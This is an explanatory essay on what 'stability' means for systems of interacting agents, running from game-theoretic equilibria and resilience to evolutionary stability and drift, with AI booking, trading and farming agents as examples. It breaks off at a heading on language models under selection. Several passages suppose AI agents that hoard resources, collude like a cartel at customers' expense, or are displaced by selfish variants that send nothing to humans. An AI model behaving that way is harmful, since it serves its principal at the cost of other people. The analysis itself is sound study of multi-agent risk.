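# What "stable" means for systems of interacting agents: equilibrium, invasion, dynamics, shocks and lasting safety

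## What is being claimed when a group of agents is called stable?

In the study of interacting agents, "stability" refers to several properties that concern whether a group's behaviour lasts. Economists use the word for traders in a market, biologists for animals in a habitat and computer scientists for programs on a network, often with different meanings. A group may be stable because no member gains by changing its behaviour alone (a Nash equilibrium in game theory), because newcomers who behave differently cannot spread, because behaviour returns after a small push, because the group survives large shocks, or because something that people value stays intact. A group can have some of these properties without the others.

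Several prominent AI developers claim that a large number of AI agents, each serving people well, will settle into an arrangement that is both stable and acceptable. Whether that is true depends a good deal on which kind of stability they mean.

### Agents, payoffs and change

AI researchers usually define an agent as anything that perceives its surroundings and acts on them to achieve its goals (Carichon, Khandelwal and colleagues, 2025, *The Coming Crisis of Multi-Agent Misalignment*). A strategy is the agent's rule for what to do in each situation. A payoff is a number that measures how well an outcome serves the agent's goals. Biologists also use "payoff" for how fast a type of agent spreads through a population, and in that sense the agents don't need to have goals.

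*Interactive Alignment* (Chassang, 2026) combines these ideas in a toy economy of farms run by AI agents. Half the farms grow barley and half grow hops. A barley farm and a hops farm trade to make beer, and each then decides how much of its beer to send to humans and how much to invest in expanding. Some farms die in every round. The more a surviving farm has invested, the better its chance of taking over a vacant plot, which it then runs on its own principles.

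Suppose that 90% of the farms send half their beer to humans, that the other 10% send none, and that every farm trades and makes one unit of beer. These percentages are the population state, meaning the share of the population that follows each strategy at a given moment. A farm's payoff is the beer it puts into expansion, so a sharing farm earns 0.5 and a selfish farm earns 1. The average is 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.55. Selfish farms therefore win 0.1/0.55, or about 18%, of the vacant plots. They hold only 10% of the land, so their share grows. The update rule turns today's payoffs into tomorrow's population state. Here it works by replacement, but in other cases agents learn from experience or imitate their neighbours.

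The beer that humans drink appears nowhere in that payoff. A farm can do very well by this measure while people get nothing.

The last basic term is disturbance, meaning any change from outside the update rule, as when an agent makes an error, a newcomer arrives, an agent drops out, or the payoffs shift. In Chassang's economy, the main disturbance is a mutation, in which a farm starts to follow different principles from those it inherited.

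### Five things to state

Ecologists argued for decades over whether more diverse ecosystems are more stable. Ives and Carpenter (2007) describe a literature in which theoretical results contradicted one another and theorists often disagreed with people who worked from data, partly because stability had many definitions. Grimm and Wissel (1997), in *Babel, or the ecological stability discussions*, counted 163 definitions of 70 different concepts and concluded that the general term is too ambiguous to be useful. They proposed replacing it with three narrower properties: staying essentially unchanged, returning after a temporary disturbance, and lasting through time. They also proposed that every statement about stability specify the variable of interest, the level of description, the reference state, the disturbance, and the scales of space and time.

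Anyone who calls a group of agents stable should state what is supposed to persist, against which disturbance, of what size, over what time, and under which update rule.

Measurements can refute a claim that a community is stable once the claim specifies what should persist, how closely, through which disturbances and over what period. *Ecological Stability Properties of Microbial Communities Assessed by Flow Cytometry* describes an experiment on microbes in a reactor that specified all four. The mix of populations in the whole community should persist as it stood in the last sample before each disturbance. The experimenters counted two mixes as the same if they were within 0.16 of each other on a standard measure of difference. The disturbances were pulses of changed temperature and acidity, which lasted between 2 and 11 hours, and the arrival of a second, more diverse community. The whole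 run took 435 hours.

Whether a system counts as stable depends on the time span considered, which is often overlooked. Prairie wetlands go through a cycle that takes decades, and a visitor who compares two years within it will see one community vanish and another take its place. *Alternative stable states in inherently unstable systems* proposes judging such places over a complete cycle. The wetland is stable by that standard, though it is also correct to call it unstable from one year to another. Tidal systems complete their cycle much faster, so a short study is enough to judge them.

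The microbes' biology determined the update rule in the reactor, but with learning agents someone has to choose it. For example, two radio operators might want to be on the same channel when one is on channel 1 and the other is on channel 2. If both switch at once to the channel the other was on, they will keep swapping channels and missing each other for as long as they follow that rule. If they take turns, the first switch puts them on the same channel. The operators' goals, options and starting point are the same in both cases, so the difference in outcome comes from the update rule alone.

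Changing one or two of the items can alter whether a group counts as stable, even within a single model. Chassang considers farms that share their beer with humans and refuse to trade with any farm that lacks the same commitments. If a few mutants enter a very large population once, they die out and sharing survives. If the population is finite and mutations never stop, however rare they are, selfish farms predominate almost all of the time in the long run, unless the population is very small. Someone could therefore truthfully call the sharing economy either stable or unstable by reporting only one of these results.

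Grimm and Wissel warn against inferring the "stability" of a whole system from one property in one situation. *Accounting for effects of growth rate when measuring ecological stability* reports that ecologists have found that different measures of stability sometimes show contrasting trends.

### Two meanings of "aligned"

"Aligned" is nearly as ambiguous as "stable". Many AI agents act for a person or organization, which economists call the principal. *The Coasean Singularity?* defines AI agents as autonomous systems that perceive, reason and act on behalf of human principals. An agent is aligned with its principal if it pursues what the principal wants, and aligned with human welfare if it pursues the good of people in general.

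These are no longer the same once there are two principals. Carichon and colleagues imagine four AI agents that have to deliver medical aid together after an earthquake. One acts for a humanitarian charity, two act for national governments, and one acts for a logistics company. All four principals want the aid to arrive, but the charity wants it to go where the need is greatest, each government wants its own citizens served first, and the company wants to hold down costs and honour its contracts. If there is only one aircraft and a damaged town on each side of the border, the two governments' agents cannot both succeed. Making either agent more faithful to its government would not remove the conflict, and may make it worse.

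Agents aligned with human welfare would not have this conflict, because they would all share one goal. They might still disagree about facts (such as which town has more injured people) or fail to coordinate, but none would gain from another's failure.

Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive of Meta, thinks such agents cannot exist. In Meta's open letter *The Future is for Everyone* (August 2026), he argues that people make different trade-offs between their values, so any single system would have to favour some values over others and could not be benevolent to everyone. He instead defines alignment as ensuring that an agent shares a particular person's goals.

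The objection has some merit, since "the good of people in general" requires a way to weigh one person's gain against another's loss. Two companies could each build agents that pursue human welfare but choose different weights, and their agents could clash over the aircraft much as the governments' agents did. Such agents would not be aligned with human welfare in the sense meant here, because they would not share one goal. The second meaning is therefore demanding, but it is still useful as a limiting case. If some kind of instability remains even when every agent shares a single goal, conflict between principals cannot be its cause.

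### The claim, in its holders' words

Optimism about having many AI agents is at least a decade old. In 2015 the journalist Steven Levy asked OpenAI's founders whether giving AI to everyone would also empower villains. Sam Altman answered that most humans are good and that their collective force contains the bad ones. The Future of Life Institute's *should ai be open* quotes him as saying it was likely that "many, many AIs, will work to stop the occasional bad actors".

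Zuckerberg's letter contains the fullest recent version of this argument. He wants as many people and businesses as possible to have superintelligent agents that are aligned to their users' goals and "check and compete with each other" as participants in an economy do. He argues that once billions of people use and scrutinise such agents, the agents' makers will have solved alignment to individuals' interests, and that this "should be sufficient" for a balance of power and a safe future.

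Others emphasise bargaining. In Krier's *Coasean Bargaining at Scale*, every person has an advocate agent that negotiates with millions of others. If a child on your street has asthma, your agent announces a high price for diesel lorries to pass, and a lorry's agent works out whether to pay or take another route. The essay is named after the economist Ronald Coase, who argued that people could settle such conflicts privately if bargaining took little time and money. Obadia (2026), in a programme thesis for the British research agency ARIA, also foresees agents as "faithful representatives" that negotiate on people's behalf. Krier wants a further layer of institutions above the agents, for instance to deal with residents who hold out for absurd sums, and he grants that people with political power cannot credibly promise not to exploit it.

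All of these authors rely on the first meaning of "aligned". Zuckerberg rejects the second outright.

His version only partly specifies the five items. A balance of power that favours individuals should persist, and the update rule is something like market competition. The disturbances include criminals, overbearing governments and an AI that improves itself. He sets no time span. On size, he concedes that a self-improving system with a fraction of the world's computing power could conceivably outgrow everyone else combined. He answers that several laboratories might reach that point at around the same time, and that most computing power should keep serving people's own goals. His claim therefore covers only disturbances below a certain size, and much of the dispute over whether one or many powerful AI systems would be safer depends on how likely larger disturbances are.

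A stable arrangement is not necessarily an acceptable one. *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative* (Trivedi, Jaques and colleagues, 2026) describes a fictional Friday evening in San Francisco on which rival booking agents make phantom reservations to secure seats for their users. The restaurants' agents respond by overbooking, and pricing agents respond to the apparent demand. Every agent does its job flawlessly, yet hundreds of people go without dinner while tables stand empty in fully booked restaurants. Experiments are needed to find out how groups of real models behave, but the general point does not depend on the story. The same agents with the same incentives can usually settle into several different arrangements, some much worse than others.

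### The systems that are no longer there

Much of the confidence in many-agent systems comes from observing economies and ecosystems, which contain enormous numbers of competing agents and mostly seem to persist. Sceptics reply that the systems that did not persist are no longer there to observe.

Suppose that 100 systems start up, 90 collapse within a year, and the other ten last for decades. An observer who arrives in year twenty sees only those ten and may well conclude that systems of this kind are stable, though only one in ten survived. Looking only at what survives can also hide losses inside a system that lasts. Lake Victoria still has an ecosystem, but it has lost hundreds of species of cichlid fish. Most of the bird species that lived in Guam's forests are gone, though the forests remain. Markets last for centuries while most new companies fail. A system that includes humans could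 likewise last while the humans in it do not, so its survival alone would be little comfort.

Survivorship bias removes a piece of evidence for stability without supplying evidence against it. The observer in year twenty would see the same ten survivors if only ten systems had ever started, and the true survival rate would then be ten in ten. Distinguishing that history from one in which other systems failed requires a count of the failures. The bias can be corrected where failures are recorded, as they are for companies and fish.

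The reply also doesn't answer arguments that rest on a mechanism instead of a track record. Zuckerberg writes, for example, that if only one person had a superintelligent lawyer, that person would win cases they deserved to lose, but if everyone had one, the advantage would cancel out. This may be wrong, and litigation suits the argument better than most cases because a court sets the rules and enforces the verdict. But to show that it is wrong, one has to examine how the agents' choices affect each other, and pointing to survivorship doesn't do that.

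### Two hunters

We can examine this with a small example, the stag hunt. Two hunters are each looking for food for their own household. In the morning, each must decide whether to hunt a stag or catch hares, without knowing what the other has decided. Catching a stag takes both hunters, but either can catch hares alone.

| | Partner hunts stag | Partner catches hares |
|---|---|---|
| Hunt stag | 4 | 0 |
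| Catch hares | 3 | 3 |

The numbers are the payoffs to the hunter who chooses the row. That hunter gets 4 for hunting the stag if the partner hunts it too and 0 otherwise, and gets 3 for hunting hares whatever the partner does.

Each hunter in this example is aligned with a principal, the hunter's own household. A hunter aligned with human welfare would count the food that reaches both households: 8 if both hunt the stag, 6 if both catch hares, and 3 if they split up. The example also extends to a large population of hunters who pair off at random every morning. The population state is then the share of hunters who set out for the stag.

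## When does no agent gain by changing course alone?

Suppose both hunters set out for the stag. A hunter who switched to hares would get 3 instead of 4, so neither has a reason to switch alone. The same holds if both catch hares, because a hunter who went after the stag alone would get 0 instead of 3. Each of these pairs of choices is a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies from which no agent gains by changing only its own strategy. Both equilibria are strict, because any such change leaves the hunter who makes it worse off.

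The mathematician John Nash introduced the idea in a two-page note, *Equilibrium Points in n-Person Games* (Nash 1949), which appeared in print in January 1950. He wrote that one set of strategies "counters" another if each player's strategy in the first set is the best reply to the other players' strategies in the second. An equilibrium is a set that counters itself, so no player can gain by changing strategy alone.

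Nash also let players randomise, which he called using a mixed strategy. If your partner hunts the stag with probability p, hunting the stag gives you 4p on average and catching hares gives you 3. The two are equal when p is 3/4. Nash (1951) showed in *Non-Cooperative Games* that in equilibrium players mix only strategies that all give them the highest payoff available. Each hunter will therefore mix only if the other hunts the stag with probability exactly 3/4. This gives the stag hunt its third equilibrium, in which both hunt the stag with that probability. They catch it on 9 mornings in 16, both catch hares on 1, and on the other 6 one of them catches nothing. Each averages 3, which is no better than catching hares every day. The equilibrium isn't strict, because a hunter who always caught hares instead would still average 3.

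Nash proved that every finite game, meaning one with finitely many players and options, has at least one equilibrium if players may randomise. His 1951 proof uses a rule that shifts each player's mix of options towards those that do better than the mix as a whole. If both hunters hunt the stag with probability 0.9, hunting the stag has an expected payoff of 3.6, compared with 3.54 for the mix. The rule adds the difference of 0.06 to the stag's weight and rescales, which gives 0.96/1.06, or about 0.906. An equilibrium is a combination of mixes that the rule leaves unchanged, and Brouwer's fixed-point theorem implies that at least one exists.

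The theorem does not guarantee that agents will reach an equilibrium. If two hunters started at 0.7, just below the mixed equilibrium, and followed Nash's rule, they would move to about 0.61, further from it.

### What the definition leaves out

In his lecture slides *Beyond Nash Equilibrium*, the computer scientist Joseph Halpern asks how agents can learn what the others are doing if they play only once, which equilibrium they will play if there are several, and why an agent should expect the others to play their part even if there is only one. The definition of equilibrium answers none of these questions. One of Nash's own examples has two equilibria, one that pays the first player 1 and the second player 2, and another that pays them 2 and 1. The definition doesn't favour either, but Nash reports that in trials people tended towards the first equilibrium. This may be because the choices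 that lead to it are safer. They risk a loss of at most 1 for either player, while the alternatives risk a loss of 4.

The definition also doesn't cover what happens after an error. Suppose the hunters have always hunted the stag, and one morning the first catches hares by mistake. If each then makes the best reply to what the other did the day before, the first goes back to the stag while the second switches to hares. They swap every day after that, never hunting the same thing, and each averages 1.5, half of what either could earn by catching hares every day. If the second hunter had ignored the mistake, both would have hunted the stag again the next morning, but both hunting the stag is a strict equilibrium in either case.

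Nash assumed that each player acts "without collaboration or communication with any of the others". Two hunters who both catch hares would each gain 1 by agreeing to hunt the stag, but that agreement changes two strategies at once, so both catching hares is still an equilibrium. AI agents that exchange messages can easily make such agreements.

Finally, an equilibrium need not be any good, and this matters most for the claim about aligned agents.

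### Faithful agents in a prisoner's dilemma

Suppose two agents book restaurant tables for different users, much like those in the story by Trivedi and colleagues. Each can book one table, or hoard several and cancel the spares late. A game of this shape is called a prisoner's dilemma. The payoffs below come from the one in *Coalition-Proof Equilibrium* (Moreno and Wooders, 1996) and go to the agent that chooses the row.

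| | Other agent books one | Other agent hoards |
|---|---|---|
| Book one | 1 | −1 |
| Hoard | 2 | 0 |

Hoarding yields 1 more whatever the other agent does, so both agents hoard, and both users get 0 when they could have had 1. This is the game's only equilibrium, and it is strict.

Neither agent has malfunctioned or betrayed anyone. An agent more faithful to its user would hoard more reliably. Power is also perfectly balanced, as Zuckerberg hopes it will be when everyone has a capable agent. His example of lawyers has the same weakness, because if both sides hire one and the advantages cancel out, both have still paid the fee.

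Krier's institutions could help here. Nash distinguished games like this one from games in which players can make agreements that an umpire enforces. An umpire who fined hoarders more than 1 would make booking a single table the better choice for each agent, whatever the other did. This depends on the fine, however, so someone has to detect hoarding and collect the money.

Agents aligned with human welfare would not need a fine, because they would count the total benefit to both users. That total is 2 if both agents book one table, 1 if only one hoards, and 0 if both do. Booking one table therefore adds 1 to the total whatever the other agent does, so neither agent has a reason to hoard.

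Other problems remain even when agents share one goal. Suppose two agents that both pursue human welfare must each adopt standard A or standard B. People gain 10 if both choose A, 5 if both choose B, and nothing if the choices differ.

| | Other agent chooses A | Other agent chooses B |
|---|---|---|
| Choose A | 10 | 0 |
| Choose B | 0 | 5 |

Both choosing A is an equilibrium, because no change can improve on the highest payoff in the game. The same reasoning works for any game in which all agents share one payoff, so the best outcome in such a game is always an equilibrium. Unfortunately, both choosing B is one too. An agent that switched to A alone would cut the benefit from 5 to 0, and the better it served human welfare, the more firmly it would refuse. (There is also a mixed equilibrium, in which each chooses A with probability 1/3 and people gain about 3.3 on average.)

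Nash's paper includes a game in which both players get 1 if both pick the first option and 0 otherwise. The players are also in equilibrium if both pick the second option, but Nash gives this as an example of instability, since a player loses nothing by trying the first. Standard B doesn't have this weakness, because a player who tries A alone loses 5.

Hunters who count both households' food can also both keep hunting hares, because one who switches to the stag alone cuts the total from 6 to 3. Their shared goal does make them more willing to hunt the stag. They need the partner to hunt it with a probability above only 3/8, compared with 3/4 for hunters who care only about their own household. Aligning agents with human welfare therefore removes the conflict between their principals, but it does not guarantee that the agents will choose the best equilibrium.

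### When the same agents meet again

Agents that meet repeatedly can punish each other, which gives faithful agents a way out of the prisoner's dilemma. Suppose the two booking agents have a probability d of meeting again after each evening. Each books one table until the other hoards, then hoards every evening after that. An agent that keeps booking one table expects a total of 1 + d + d² + … = 1/(1 − d). One that hoards gets 2 that evening and 0 afterwards. Restraint is an equilibrium if 1/(1 − d) is at least 2, so d must be at least 1/2. At a 90% chance of meeting again, restraint is worth 10 and hoarding is worth 2.

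The general result is called the folk theorem because game theorists knew it long before anyone published it. For any average payoffs that the players could produce by some pattern of play, and that give each player more than the others could hold that player down to, the repeated game has an equilibrium with those averages if the players are patient enough. One booking agent can hold the other down to 0 by hoarding, so the theorem covers any achievable pair of averages that are both above 0.

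These include some unattractive arrangements. Suppose that every third evening the first agent hoards while the second books one table, and that on other evenings both book one. The first averages 4/3 and the second 1/3. If the second agent ever hoards, both will hoard on every later evening and it will get 0 each time. Once the chance of another meeting is above about 83%, the second agent does best to accept the arrangement. It is also still an equilibrium for both agents to hoard every evening.

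The effects on people outside the game also matter. If the two agents set prices for rival shops, undercutting takes the place of hoarding, and the restraint that gets them out of the dilemma is a cartel. Both agents serve their principals well, but customers pay higher prices. The folk theorem supports this arrangement just as it supports honest booking, so knowing that patient agents are in equilibrium tells us very little about what they are doing.

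The prediction can also depend on small details. Halpern notes that if both players know how many rounds there will be, the only equilibrium is to defect (the usual term for the hoarder's choice) every time. Both defect in the last round because there is no later cooperation to protect. They then have no reason to cooperate in the round before, and so on back to the first. Yet people typically cooperate in such games and do better for it. Halpern adds a small penalty for using memory and assumes that players value later payoffs somewhat less. In a long enough game, it is then an equilibrium for both to play tit-for-tat, which means cooperating at first and then copying the other player's last move. A player would gain less from one late defection than they would lose by keeping count of the rounds.

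### Groups that change course together

The economist Robert Aumann proposed a stricter test in 1959. *Acceptable Points in Games of Perfect Information* (Aumann, 1960) defines a strong equilibrium as a set of strategies from which no group can change course together and make all its members better off while everyone else carries on as before. The test adds a further disturbance, an agreement among any number of agents, including all of them.

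This rules out both catching hares and both choosing B, since the pair would gain by switching together. When all agents share one payoff, a best outcome is always a strong equilibrium, because no group can improve on it. Agents aligned with human welfare therefore always have a strong equilibrium, at least in a finite game, and every such equilibrium is a best outcome. If they can talk and trust each other's messages, they can leave a worse equilibrium together.

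Faithful agents have no such guarantee. Moreno and Wooders point out that the prisoner's dilemma has no strong equilibrium. If both agents hoard, both gain by stopping together, and from any other outcome, an agent that isn't hoarding can gain by starting to. A strong equilibrium has to withstand changes by groups of every size, and Nash's existence theorem covers only changes by a single agent.

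Some games with separate payoffs have a strong equilibrium, in which no group of players can all gain by switching together. Suppose four radio stations at the corners of a square share two channels, and each wants a different channel from its two neighbours. If the top two use channel 1 and the bottom two use channel 2, every station clashes with one neighbour, and none can gain by switching alone. If the two stations on the right swap channels, all the clashes vanish. Palma, Rizzo and Mocenni (2026), in *Symbiosis as a systemic catalyst and the impossibility of coalitions*, offer a proof that in every network game of this type, with any number of channels, an assignment with the fewest possible clashes is a strong equilibrium.

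Repetition also helps, though it brings back some of the vagueness. Aumann considered a game repeated forever in which players care only about their long-run average payoff. He proved that a strong equilibrium can produce a given set of payoffs exactly when, for every group of players, those outside the group could stop its members from all getting more. In the repeated booking game, this excludes constant hoarding, because the two agents could both do better together and there are no outsiders to stop them. It still allows the lopsided deal of 4/3 and 1/3, because no pattern of play gives both agents more.

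Bernheim, Peleg and Whinston (1987), in *Coalition-Proof Nash Equilibria I*, considered agents that can talk freely but cannot make binding agreements. A coalition-proof equilibrium must withstand only those joint changes from which no smaller part of the group would want to break away in turn. Two booking agents might agree to stop hoarding, but each would then do better by hoarding again, so both hoarding is coalition-proof. This weaker test gives the prisoner's dilemma an equilibrium again, but one in which both agents do worse than if neither hoarded.

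Even this test can leave a game with no equilibrium. In an example from Moreno and Wooders, three players each choose heads or tails. If all three match, players 1 and 2 win a penny each and player 3 loses two. Otherwise player 3 wins two and the others lose one each. When all three choose at random, they match a quarter of the time, so players 1 and 2 lose half a penny each on average. If players 1 and 2 both choose heads instead, they match player 3 half the time and break even, and neither would gain by then switching alone. Players 1 and 2 can also gain by changing course together from either of the game's other two Nash equilibria. Moreno and Wooders resolve this example by letting players randomise together. Players 1 and 2 both follow a single coin toss while player 3 chooses at random, and no group can then gain. Moreno and Wooders also show that some other games have no equilibrium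 even with joint randomising.

### Colluding and faulty agents

All these tests assume that agents change course only when they gain by it, which is often untrue. On the file-sharing network Gnutella, users could download files whether or not they shared any, and sharing used bandwidth and risked lawsuits. Abraham, Alvisi and Halpern (2011), in *Distributed Computing Meets Game Theory*, cite studies in which almost 70% of users shared nothing, but the rest shared anyway. Agents may also violate the assumption because they are faulty, badly configured or malicious.

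An earlier paper with the same main title, *Distributed Computing Meets Game Theory* (Abraham, Dolev and colleagues, 2006), separates two requirements. An equilibrium is k-resilient if no group of up to k agents can make any member better off by changing course together. This is stricter than Aumann's condition for groups of that size, which rules out only changes that benefit every member. Abraham and colleagues chose the stricter version because one agent might have hijacked the others or be paying them. An equilibrium is t-immune if nothing that up to t agents do can make the rest worse off.

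The 2011 paper shows that an equilibrium can withstand collusion but not a single faulty agent. A group of agents meets to bargain. If all stay, each gets 2. Anyone who leaves gets 1, and anyone who stays after someone has left gets 0. Collusion can't improve on everyone staying, because 2 is the most anyone can get, but if one faulty agent leaves, those who stay get 0. If each of 100 agents leaves by mistake 1% of the time, the chance that any given agent's 99 partners all stay is only about 37%. Staying is then worth about 0.74 on average, less than the 1 an agent gets by leaving.

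Applied to the equilibria from the games above (leaving out the mixed ones), the tests give conflicting answers:

| Equilibrium | Strong? | Coalition-proof? | Immune to one faulty agent? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both hunt stag | Yes | Yes | No |
| Both catch hares | No | No | Yes |
| Both choose A | Yes | Yes | No |
| Both choose B | No | No | No |
| Both hoard tables | No | Yes | Yes |

None of them passes all three. Catching hares is safe against a faulty partner because it doesn't depend on the partner, and it yields less than hunting the stag for the same reason. Sharing a goal does not protect agents from faults. If two welfare-aligned agents are using standard A and one chooses B by mistake, people get nothing.

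An equilibrium is (k, t)-robust if it meets both requirements and groups of k still cannot gain when t other agents misbehave. The 2011 paper explains why this is often impossible even for k = t = 1. Suppose a useful task requires agents to send messages, and sending each one slightly lowers the sender's utility. If agent i is supposed to send the first message to agent j, but j is faulty and never communicates, i gains by not sending it. This holds for any number of agents. In the equilibrium that remains, no agent sends a message, so the task is not done.

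Designers can sometimes build a game that does better. In secret sharing, each agent holds one piece of a secret, and recovering it takes all the pieces. An agent that held back its piece while the others revealed theirs would learn the secret alone. In the 2006 solution, a trusted go-between hands out new pieces every round. With probability a, the pieces contain the secret. Otherwise they are worthless, and no agent can tell which until all have shared. If anyone holds back, the game stops. Suppose that learning the secret alone is worth 4 to an agent, that everyone learning it is worth 1, and that nobody learning it is worth 0. Holding back then earns 4a on average, which is no better than the 1 from sharing as long as a is at most 1/4. When a is 1/4, the agents learn the secret after four rounds on average. The solution works even against a group of all but one of the agents.

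If there are enough agents, they can often replace the go-between by exchanging messages. Halpern reports that, with k colluders and t faulty agents, this is possible without knowing anyone's payoffs when there are more than 3k + 3t agents in total, but not in general when there are fewer. Withstanding one colluder and one faulty agent therefore takes at least seven agents, and withstanding two of each takes at least thirteen.

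Resilience also has practical drawbacks. The 2011 paper describes backup and streaming systems that resist selfish behaviour but make computers send junk data to even out their bandwidth use. These systems also do not let members join or leave while they are running. Another streaming system tolerates a little cheating, as long as no one can gain more than about 10% from it, which allows members to come and go.

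## When can newcomers with different behaviour not spread?

Nash's definition concerns agents that could choose differently. Animals mostly inherit their behaviour, so the biologists John Maynard Smith and George Price proposed another test in *The logic of animal conflict* (1973). A strategy is an evolutionarily stable strategy, or ESS, if a few mutants following any other strategy would do worse than the rest of a population that follows it.

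Write V(S, T) for the payoff to an agent that plays S against one that plays T. To be an ESS, S must meet one of two conditions against every other strategy T:

- First condition: V(S, S) > V(T, S).
- Second condition: V(S, S) = V(T, S), and V(S, T) > V(T, T).

Suppose 99% of agents play S, 1% play T, and everyone meets at random. Both kinds of agent spend 99% of their meetings with S players, so whichever does better against S will normally do better overall. If they do equally well against S, the result depends on the other 1% of meetings. To stop T from spreading, S players must then do better against T players than T players do against each other.

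Either way, V(S, S) is at least as large as V(T, S), so an agent can't gain by being the only one to switch from S. Every ESS is therefore a Nash equilibrium when everyone plays it. Not every Nash equilibrium is an ESS, because one that isn't strict also has to pass the tie-break. In Nash's own example of instability, players score 1 if both pick the first option and 0 otherwise. Everyone picking the second option is an equilibrium, but it fails the tie-break because newcomers who pick the first lose nothing and get 1 whenever they meet each other, so they spread.

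Both pure strategies in the stag hunt are ESSs because both equilibria are strict and so meet the first condition. But the mixed equilibrium is not an ESS. If everyone hunts the stag with probability 3/4, a newcomer averages 3 whatever it does, so the tie-break applies. Newcomers who always hunt the stag get 4 from each other, while a mixer who meets one of them averages 3/4 × 4 + 1/4 × 3 = 3.75, so the stag hunters spread. Hare catchers would spread too, since they get 3 from each other and a mixer who meets one averages only 0.75.

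In other games, an ESS can be a mixture of behaviours. Suppose two agents want the same aircraft and each can insist or give way. If both give way, they share it and get 1 each. If only one insists, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. If both insist, they quarrel and get -1 each. Insisting half the time is an ESS here and gives each agent 0.5 on average. Everyone would get 1 if all gave way, but then a newcomer who insisted would get 2.

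This test uses the payoffs that determine which agents spread, which may differ from what the agents are pursuing. For example, agents aligned with human welfare don't hoard in the one-off booking game. But suppose users switch to another kind of agent when it gets its users more. A hoarder among restrained agents gets its user 2, while the others get theirs 1, so users replace the welfare-aligned agents with hoarders, even though the welfare-aligned agents' goals haven't changed. Welfare-aligned agents may do better if they can refuse to deal with hoarders, as Chassang's sharing farms refuse to trade with selfish ones.

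### Drift in the repeated prisoner's dilemma

Suppose all booking agents play tit-for-tat and, after each evening, any pair has a 90% chance of meeting again. Restraint is then worth 10 and constant hoarding only 2, as under the threat of permanent hoarding. If a few hoarders joined, they would die out.

A newcomer that books one table every evening, whatever its partner does, also gets 10, because nobody around it hoards and so it behaves just like the others. It does as well against its own kind as tit-for-tat does against it, so the tie-break doesn't remove it. Tit-for-tat is therefore not an ESS but only neutrally stable, which means that no rare newcomer does better but some may do equally well. The number of these unconditional cooperators can then rise or fall by chance, which biologists call neutral drift.

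Drift matters because a hoarder gets 20 from an unconditional cooperator. If unconditional cooperators make up a share u of the population, a rare hoarder averages 2(1 − u) + 20u = 2 + 18u, while almost everyone else gets 10. Hoarders spread once u passes 8/18, or about 44%. Everyone cooperates until hoarders arrive, so an observer watching behaviour would not see the drift before then.

Boyd and Lorberbaum (1987), in *No pure strategy is evolutionarily stable in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma game*, argued that every strategy that does not randomise has this kind of weakness. Brembs (1996), in *Chaos, cheating and cooperation*, explains the argument with two kinds of newcomer. One plays tit-for-two-tats, retaliating only after two defections in a row. The other defects at the first meeting and then copies its partner's previous move.

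With the booking payoffs, a tit-for-tat agent that meets the second sort, which hoards first, ends up taking turns with it to hoard, and its expected total payoff is about 4.2. A tit-for-two-tats agent does not retaliate after the first offence, so the pair cooperate from the second evening on and its expected total payoff is 8. The two rules do equally well against everyone else. Tit-for-two-tats will therefore displace tit-for-tat if a few agents that hoard first keep arriving, though neither sort of newcomer has an advantage by itself.

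According to Brembs, Boyd and Lorberbaum's proof applies whenever another meeting is likely enough. In the booking game, the probability must be above 1/2. Brembs also reports that Lorberbaum extended the result to randomised strategies in 1994.

Populations of hoarders are open to drift as well. An agent that hoards first and then copies its partner behaves just like the hoarders around it, so it can become common by chance. More forgiving newcomers can then cooperate with such agents and spread. García and van Veelen (2016), in *In and out of equilibrium I*, showed that if the game is likely enough to continue, some neutral mutant can always drift into a population at equilibrium and give another mutant an advantage. According to *No Strategy Can Win in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, populations with an unlimited range of strategies keep moving between equilibria, some much more cooperative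 than others.

### Errors and the cost of remembering

Drift depends on differences in strategy that never show in behaviour, but mistakes can reveal them. If agents occasionally hoard by accident, a conditional cooperator retaliates and an unconditional one doesn't, so their payoffs differ. *Mistakes allow evolutionary stability in the repeated prisoner's dilemma game* (1989) shows that a strategy that doesn't randomise can then be an ESS, provided it is the best reply to itself after every possible sequence of moves. A modified tit-for-tat meets this condition, but ordinary tit-for-tat doesn't, because one mistake makes two such agents take turns hoarding, and an agent would do better not to retaliate. Always hoarding also meets the condition, so mistakes can stabilise hoarding as well as cooperation.

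Mistakes don't always stop drift. Brembs describes simulations by Martin Nowak and Karl Sigmund in which players sometimes made mistakes and a random new strategy arrived about every hundred generations. In one run, a strategy close to tit-for-tat displaced the defectors after 92,000 generations, then lost out to a more forgiving one. Still more forgiving strategies drifted in, and defectors took over again. A rule called Pavlov, which repeats its last move after a good result and changes it after a bad one, eventually won. Pavlov exploits unconditional cooperators, which keeps them from building up. Pavlov or a similar strategy prevailed in more than 80% of the 40 runs.

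Another reply is that complicated rules take more resources to run, which also breaks ties. But this can hurt conditional cooperators. If remembering a partner's last move takes any resources, an unconditional cooperator does slightly better than the tit-for-tat agents around it and spreads without needing luck. Always hoarding becomes an ESS, because a newcomer with a more complicated rule uses more resources and gains nothing.

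Memory is worth having only if there are enough hoarders. With a 90% chance of meeting again, a tit-for-tat agent loses 1 to a hoarder and an unconditional cooperator loses 10, so memory saves 9. If memory reduces an agent's payoff by c per partner, it is worth having once hoarders make up more than c/9 of the population. When c is 0.09, more than 1% of agents must be hoarders.

### What counts as a mutant?

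A mutant among AI agents could be a new version of a model, an edited instruction file, or a competitor's product. An edited file most resembles a biological mutation because it may begin with a single agent and spread as other operators copy it. A competitor's product may also start with few users.

The ESS test covers only one type of mutant at a time, so it misses cases like tit-for-tat's defeat by two types together. It also assumes a population so large that chance has no effect. Among a dozen agents, a type that does worse on average can still take over by luck, and if mutations never stop, such takeovers can determine which types prevail in the long run.

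The result also depends on which mutants are considered. Russell, Leung and Turrini (2026), in *Convergence of Replicator Dynamics in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma with Restarts*, study agents that each follow a fixed sequence of moves and then repeat the last move forever. If two partners' moves differ, both restart their sequences. An agent gets 5 for defecting against a cooperator, 3 if both cooperate, 1 if both defect and 0 for cooperating with a defector.

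If sequences have only two moves, and agents value the future almost as much as the present, always defecting is the only equilibrium. With a third move, defecting twice and then cooperating forever also becomes an ESS. Agents that do this average close to 3. An agent that also defects on the third move gets 1, 1 and 5 before everything restarts, which averages about 2.3. Russell and colleagues find that always defecting dies out as sequences get longer.

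Nobody can list every rule that future models might follow. Mutations in animals happen by chance, whereas developers look for products that beat the ones already in use. A series of newcomers that would take ages to arise by chance could therefore appear quickly if each one were profitable.

### Language models under simulated selection

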